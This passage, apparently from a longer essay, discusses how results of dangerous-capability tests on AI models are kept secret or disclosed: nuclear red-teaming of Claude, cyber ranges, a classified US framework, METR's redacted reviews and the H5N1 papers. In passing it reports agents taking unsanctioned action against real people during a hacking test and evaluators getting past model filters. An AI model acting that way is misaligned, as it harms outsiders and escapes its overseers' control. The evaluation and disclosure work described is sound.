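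### Secret from the start

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons are secret from the moment they exist, even if the person who produced them has never worked for the government, and they stay secret until the government declassifies them. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. Most other information becomes a government secret only when an official decides to classify it. Under the born secret rule, a physicist at an AI company who worked out the correct answer to a test question about weapon design could be creating a secret that she has no right to hold.

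The rule was challenged in 1979, after Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb using public sources and interviews. The government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the rule binds private citizens who use only public material.

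American export controls on arms and dual-use technology are another obstacle because they cover technical information as well as goods. Showing such information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company with foreign engineers on its safety team may need a licence before sharing an answer key with them.

A private tester may not know the right answer, and may not be allowed to write it down if he works it out. A government physicist can't mark the test for him, because confirming that an answer is right reveals the secret. If the tester sent in twenty guesses, for example, marking the correct one would give him the answer.

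Few other subjects are as closed as this. Most of the knowledge in a test like VCT comes from ordinary laboratory practice, and private firms build their own hacking tests. In both fields, governments mainly contribute what their agencies know about attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

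### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could use the model to help develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The model ran on Amazon cloud servers that the department already maintained for Top Secret work, according to a summary of WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

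Because the model went to the testers, they could enter classified questions without revealing them to Anthropic. Guarded servers and vetted staff provided the protection that encryption provides in sealed hardware.

After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a safeguard. Anthropic gives the fullest account of how they did it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
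2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. The company generated test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

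The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038/0.052 ≈ 0.73). The test had slightly more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts on average would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

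Even a small false-alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise 999 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. But the company published no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic, so the 96% applies only to a test made up of fairly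 clear cases.

### What did the public learn about Claude?

The public learned almost nothing about Claude's knowledge. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, and the classifier's accuracy is not evidence either way, because a filter can detect a dangerous question whether or not the model can answer it. The NNSA may have been willing to help build a filter because its testers found something worrying, but it may equally have been taking a sensible precaution against later models.

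Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute with a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. WIRED adds that the basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot.

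Morland's article is a good reason to doubt Khlaaf's argument. Morland had no access to secrets either, yet the government thought his work dangerous enough to go to court. A model that has read far more of the public literature than any journalist might also piece together something the government considers secret. North Korea's success is weak evidence too, since a state that succeeded without help doesn't show how much help would benefit a less capable one. Its success does support the view that materials and industry are a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

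But these replies only show that the danger is possible. The NNSA's testers are in a good position to know whether it is real, and they could in principle settle much of the argument by stating whether Claude told them anything that an ordinary search would not have found. If they said "yes", they would create an attention hazard, because attackers would learn that the model is worth asking. The agency can't avoid this by announcing only reassuring results, because people would soon take silence to mean "yes". It would have to either commit to publishing before it knew the result or publish nothing.

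### The British and American institutes

Two government bodies test models across a wider range of subjects. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 leading systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The report's charts use only a subset of a larger private collection of tasks. Readers can follow the trend without seeing all the questions, but they have to trust AISI that the subset is representative.

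AISI also publishes findings on individual models, software for running tests and, to its credit, accounts of its own failures. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. The incident suggests that a test of dangerous abilities can do harm even if none of its questions leak. In October 2026 AISI published an update on the changes it had made to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

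The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose testing is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available before release since 2024, and other leading companies have since done the same, according to an opinion piece from the James Madison Institute. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

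Both institutes can get much better access than most outside testers. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and live scores from its filters. The institutes found several ways past early versions of those filters, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system. This part of their work became public through Anthropic's own account, which described the weaknesses in general terms.

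Governments with good access to a model may still have too little time to test it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the British institute says the institute committed early to automated tests, partly because it often has only a short time before a model's release.

### A closed test with an open result

The British AI Security Institute's most recent hacking test shows how much a government can publish about a test while keeping the test itself private. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. To succeed, the model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when something fails. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research.

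Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
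|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute also published facts that make this result less alarming. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the range had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords. In effect, they started inside the company's network, so the test is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

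Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the test used only one network, and more runs on it can't show how the model would do on another.

Other testers provide a partial check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the private firm's own hacking tests of two of the same models. In the firm's hardest set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult group. Two organisations using different tests thus found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had given both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating.

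Readers still can't check whether Zero Energy was as well defended as the institute believes. The institute has reason to keep the design private, because it plans to run other companies' models on the range and published solutions could end up in their training data. The solutions might also help real attackers if any of the flaws are in software that real companies use. However, the published results include the success rates, costs, conditions and the testers' own mistake, while the NNSA's work on Claude produced none of these for the model itself.

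### A secret test with secret rules

In June 2026 the US government began to build a classified testing system that could affect when companies release their models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The NSA runs the benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

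The scheme is formally voluntary. A developer may ask the government to assess whether a model meets a classified threshold for hacking ability, and may give officials up to 30 days of access before release, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The government also clears "trusted partners" to use some models early. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and a legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not have created one without authority from Congress.

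Events that summer made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently criticizes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of further controls leaves companies little choice. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to a president exercising this power alone and in secret.

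The administration finished the framework around 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the government is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them first, without oversight from outside the executive branch. The government soon supplied 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

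On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's list of these records, which total 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
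- A seven-page draft executive order covers the legal authority for the scheme. The government again cites the privacy of internal deliberations.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which partners may use a model early. The government cites national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality.

The government also claimed that it could not separate out any part of these records for release.

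Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to justify, because its tasks could show attackers which weaknesses the NSA worries about, and developers could train on them. The case for hiding the threshold is reasonable but weaker. Developers who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it, but hiding it prevents them from planning ahead and prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies it equally to rival companies.

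It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which models the framework covers, who decides, how long a decision takes or how a company can challenge it. An exam board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus and the appeals procedure. Nobody outside the government can judge whether all seven pages are so full of technical detail that no sentence can safely be published, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

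Officials in any government are tempted to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing a harmful page but rarely suffer for withholding a harmless one. Secrecy also protects them from criticism. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He may be wrong, but an administration can't easily show that if it publishes no criteria.

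### Who can check the government?

Khan also complained that the administration had not hired the experts it needed. They would be scarce even if a government tried hard to hire them, because a good tester of nuclear knowledge has to understand weapons, know how to get the best out of a language model, and hold a clearance. Few people meet all three requirements, and the same few may write the questions, mark the answers and advise on the result. A mistake in a classified answer key could therefore last for years. One remedy is to have a second cleared team mark a sample of the answers without seeing the first team's marks. The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, so it could do this without clearing anybody new.

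A second team would catch honest mistakes, but political pressure could affect both teams. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. Readers who can't see a test have to rely largely on the independence of the people who ran it, so an informal line to the White House gives them less reason to trust the result, even if nobody uses that line to alter it.

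Other countries have even less information. The United States can share nuclear weapons data with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but most countries where people use American models have no such arrangement. The United States can also restrict foreign access to the models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action against Fable as a chaotic ban on foreign users, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently does not prevent all such sharing, because the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, several days before OpenAI released it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a less close ally could have done the same, because the government has withheld the pages that contain the relevant rules.

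## How much of a result should be published, to whom and when?

The White House withheld all seven pages of its framework. Companies that report on hazard evaluations rarely need to withhold a whole report, because some parts would help an attacker much more than the rest. A developer can publish a score, share its threat model with a few specialists, and describe an exact weakness only to the people who can fix it.

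### Three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme of this kind for biological evaluations in March 2025. The public gets the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers, may also see full threat models and detailed methods. Exact weaknesses, private question sets and training data go only to those who need them in order to act, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

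Suppose a company tests a model called Crumb for knowledge of a bakery's prize rye loaf, and treats the recipe as if it were a weapon. It might divide its report like this:

| Part of the report | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A beginner might copy the loaf with Crumb's help | Every stage of the work, and where beginners get stuck | – |
| Method | 120 written questions, marked by bakers | The marking procedure, and how testers got better answers out of Crumb | Training data used to make Crumb a better baker |
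| Sample question | "Why is a [TYPE OF LOAF] gummy after a full bake?" | The same question without the gap | The other 119 questions and the answer key |
| Score | 71%, against 38% for professional bakers | Scores for each stage | – |
| Transcript | One short extract with gaps | – | Full transcripts |
| Weakness found | – | Some model can be talked out of refusing | It is Crumb, and this wording does it |

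The Forum has no category for transcripts. Full transcripts belong with the private material, because they can contain both a worked answer and the prompt that produced it.

How much to publish can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a company should publish more than usual when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, since a test that the model failed gives an attacker little help, and companies have a strong motive to exaggerate such claims. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, which leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

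The advice is less clear for an open-weight model with weak protections. The Forum favours naming models that are already public, partly so that outside security experts can help, but also warns against drawing attention to vulnerable ones.

### What should a report contain?

The tiers govern who may read a detail, but a company can avoid that question by never writing it down. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should include. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

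Much of the list is basic: how many questions the test has, who marked the answers, which version of the model took the test and with which safeguards, how uncertain the score is, and how human experts did. Other items would reveal more about the company's judgment. The company should state which results would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about their meaning.

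When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues advise the company to give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to include a statement from that body in the report. If the company does this, a grader scoring the report treats the item as present, so the company can withhold a good deal and still get full marks.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a thorough description of a bad test would score well. That description would also make the test's faults easier to find.

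Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

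The companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, but only eight were fully met by any.

Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

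OpenAI used an easier format of the same virology test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio later tested both models in a format that requires them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing this difference, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. But few readers would have guessed that o3 could score nine points higher than o1 in a different format.

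None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. Safety might explain why the companies withheld details of their methods and sample questions, though OpenAI had published a question in 2024 with the pathogen's name removed. But safety is a poor reason for not saying which scores would have changed a company's conclusion.

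Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but 2026 reports vary in detail. Reflection AI explained how many virology questions it used and how it treated refusals, but xAI left out details that readers need to interpret Grok 4.6's virology score.

### Which way should doubtful cases go?

Under the Forum's scheme, information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The Canadian government's default is openness. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to be as open as they can and to have a reason for anything they withhold. The two approaches lead to the same decision about an answer key or a mild sample question, but they would often differ on a result such as Crumb's score for each stage of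 baking, where nobody can be sure whether publication would help a rival.

The Canadian guidance gives three reasons for withholding: the questions contain dangerous knowledge, the results would show people how to get past a model's protections, or publication would contaminate later tests. Evaluators should describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset instead of publishing it, and perhaps add made-up examples. They should also consider what a reader could infer by combining details that look harmless on their own.

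Contamination is a reason to withhold test questions even when they are harmless. The guidance recommends withholding a large share of any test because developers can use a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training. This is good practice, but when evaluators say they can't publish their questions, readers should know whether the questions are hazardous or whether publishing them would only make the test less useful.

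SecureBio has a more specific rule. It withholds a detail that falls within BioTIER, its own set of prompts that models should refuse, or that outside specialists from universities, civil society or government consider hazardous. A rule like this makes decisions more consistent across reports. But BioTIER is closed, so readers can't see what it covers, and the outside specialists' advice is the main check on SecureBio's decisions.

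The rule supplements AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 choose their own methods, control the analysis, and state publicly if the developer gave them too little access. SecureBio also tries to publish its own report alongside the company's, so that nobody can take its findings out of context.

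### Gaps on the page

Evaluators can also use placeholders like those in *BioDisclose* to quote a model's answer without its hazardous parts. Crumb's answer might appear as "Replace the [INGREDIENT] with [INGREDIENT], and leave it at [TEMPERATURE] for [TIME]." Readers can see that Crumb gave specific steps in order, which is much better evidence than "the model gave concerning detail". They can't tell whether the steps would work, so the evaluator should add a specialist's verdict.

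Redaction fails if the rest of the sentence reveals what was removed. Almost any baker could complete "Replace the yeast with a [REDACTED] starter." An editor can check for this by asking specialists to fill the gaps, and should also ask a strong language model, because an attacker would use one.

Sometimes even the subject is too sensitive to name, as with SecureBio's "CA-1". Leaving out the topic protects more than redacting a few words would, but it tells readers less, so evaluators should redact only as much as they need to.

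They can also describe what they removed. METR's Sato listed what was cut from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have much less reason to worry about missing material when they know what kind it is and that it didn't affect the conclusions.

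### When the best evidence is missing

The cuts mattered far more in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment tested how credible an outside verdict is when readers can't see the reasons for it, though its subject was not weapons.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access METR had from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

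METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Their contract let them disclose this and say whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence. The report includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

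The published evidence supports the verdict only loosely. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. To narrow that range to "about twice", readers have to rely on METR's reading of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

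The British parliament could not see the material either. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The company thus decides who belongs to the "trusted networks", and in this case it did not include the legislators examining the issue.

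### What can an outsider with full access vouch for?

A reviewer who sees both versions of a report can say whether the public one is faithful to the private one. In October 2025, for example, METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and obtained more evidence from the company during the review.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out a doubt that nobody without the private version could have known about.

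The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Readers learned this on 5 November, almost four months later, so the early warning was of limited use to anyone outside the company.

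Reviewers can't vouch for evidence they never received. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. Reviewers may also misinterpret the evidence they do receive. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. A second reviewer with the same access would help with interpretation, as would a second team for a classified answer key.

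The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how much a company has withheld. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but METR found that it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, but in May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For instance, the survey had problems with its sample size and question wording. Better access had let METR find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument as well as gaps in the public account.

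The terms of a review matter too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't learn much from one review that a company chose not to block unless they know whether it blocked others. METR's terms in November, which allowed heavy redaction but let the evaluators say when a redaction mattered, may be better for readers than a veto that the company happens not to use.

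In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature when the risk is losing control of AI. That field has no settled methods, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The reviewer therefore supplies a judgment, and others need the evidence to argue with it.

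Her argument applies less strongly to a biology benchmark. If a virologist confirms that 60 answers in a closed key are right, most other virologists would reach the same result. But confirming that a model "does not pose a significant risk" depends on how the virologist infers the risk of attacks from exam scores, and specialists disagree about that inference. Attestation is therefore a good substitute for publishing the key, but not for publishing the reasoning.

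### What the law lets companies redact

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

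New York's RAISE Act also lets developers redact to protect trade secrets and public safety. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the bloc's AI law, requires even less publication. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. But they must give the EU's AI Office their full reports, with only the redactions that national security laws require.

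Readers would be better off if companies had to publish a reason for each passage they remove, as they do under California's rule, and also give an official the removed text, as they do under the European one. A company's reason is more credible when an official can compare it with what the company removed.

All three sets of rules accept commercial secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold information, so a company protecting a trade secret has no legal need to pretend that it is protecting the public.

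### Waiting for a patch

Computer security has a well-established way to decide when to publish a dangerous finding. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team usually waits 30 days after the release before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

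The deadline is essential because without one, a maker could leave the flaw in place indefinitely and ask the researcher to keep quiet for everyone's safety. Makers have a strong incentive to act when they know the flaw will be published even if they have done nothing. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was involved and when the deadline would expire, so the public learns that a problem exists but not how to exploit it.

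The Frontier Model Forum borrows from this practice. It suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This suits a prompt wording that gets past a commercial model's filters, because the developer can update the filters on its own servers and every user gets the fix at once. Ordinary software stays vulnerable until its users install the update. But the same wording may work on other companies' models, so the tester may have to warn several developers before publishing.

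The comparison fails when the problem is what the model knows. A patch corrects a mistake in a program, but a model that answers virology questions correctly is working as intended. Developers can add a filter or try to make the model unlearn the knowledge, but neither helps with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The weakness would still be there when the 12-month deadline expired.

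The material in the test outlasts the model, because a correct answer about a pathogen will still be correct after everyone has stopped using the model that gave it. No company can remove that danger with a patch, though a vaccine or more careful screening of DNA orders may reduce it. It makes more sense to review the decision about publishing an answer key or a threat model when defences like these change than to set a date in advance.

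Fixed release dates are better suited to commercial secrets, most of which lose their value quickly in such a fast-moving field. Anthropic could promise to release the evidence behind METR's assessment after 12 or 18 months, except for any methods its rivals still hadn't discovered. Outsiders could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and would know how far to trust its next assessment.

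### Is safety a cover for commercial secrecy?

Critics suspect, with reason, that companies use danger as an excuse to protect their business. The Forum's members are the companies whose models the reports describe, and the Forum cites both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons to keep training data private. Ho and Berg also doubted that safety explained every gap in developers' reports.

Reed and colleagues found omissions such as the number of questions in a benchmark or the scores of human experts. Neither safety nor commercial secrecy can explain these, because anyone could look up the numbers in the benchmark's own paper. Haste is a more likely explanation, since McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules.

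Anthropic has been fairly open that it withholds some information for commercial reasons. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. White's letter to the committee likewise described the missing evidence as "highly commercially sensitive".

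Redactions are harder to judge when there is both a safety reason and a commercial reason for them. Anthropic also said that the evidence it removed from METR's report could accelerate other AI developers. Someone who fears a race between companies would consider that a safety reason, while a shareholder would consider it a commercial one. Either reason would lead to the same redaction, so readers can't tell from the redaction which one decided the matter.

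A company's choice of readers is better evidence of why it withholds a result. A company worried about terrorists can safely show a threat model to a rival's safety team, as the Forum's second tier allows, but one worried about the rival would avoid doing so. A company that cites misuse but refuses to share even with vetted specialists at other firms or in government should have to explain why.

Most companies probably withhold results for both safety and commercial reasons, but the hazards can still be real. An answer key for work on dangerous viruses should stay private even if its owner also profits from the secrecy. Readers need each gap labeled "hazard" or "commercial", unless the label itself would give something away. An outside reviewer who has read the full text could confirm the labels, so a company that used "hazard" too freely would risk having the reviewer say so.

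## What happened when a US board asked for two bird flu papers to be redacted?

In late 2011 a US government board asked two teams of virologists, and the journals about to publish their work, to cut the methods from two papers on bird flu. The teams reluctantly agreed, but by June 2012 both papers had been published with their methods.

### Principles without a procedure

The argument over publishing research that could help an attacker was already ten years old when the board made its request. In October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to several public figures in the United States, and biologists came under pressure over what an attacker might learn from their journals. In 2002 *Science* published a paper by a team that had made live poliovirus from scratch, and a congressman accused the journal of printing a "blueprint" for terrorists (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU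 Export Regulations*).

In 2003 a group of journal editors issued a joint statement on such papers. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out the principles. A paper needs enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, but editors should consider changing or refusing it if the potential harm outweighs the potential benefit. The editors did not arrange any way to get the missing parts to scientists who needed them.

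The next year a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that called for close scrutiny, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts. The Fink report also recommended a national advisory board, according to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, manages the board, which can only advise.

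The board's first members took their oath in June 2005, and within months they had to judge two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed around 50 million people. An opinion article in the *New York Times* called the virus's published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". According to NTI, the board unanimously recommended full publication because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the bird flu dispute, later said he had some regrets and wished the board had had more time. His remarks appear in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature*.

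In 2007 the board advised the government to have scientists report risky projects at the earliest stage, and to develop ways of publishing sensitive work for a restricted audience. Little came of either idea, largely because scientists resisted new paperwork. So when the board later wanted to restrict a paper, nobody had worked out how to do it.

### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. The true rate was probably lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. In 2006 an NIH panel asked for research on that question. NIH then funded projects by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo.

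Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Fouchier's was a form of H5N1, while Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. The experiments showed that airborne spread between mammals was possible, but not how likely it was to arise in nature or how the viruses would behave in people.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His most important finding, that such a virus could be made, was therefore public before the board reviewed his paper. In Bostrom's terms, this finding was an idea hazard, and the board could now restrict only the data.

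### The board's first answer

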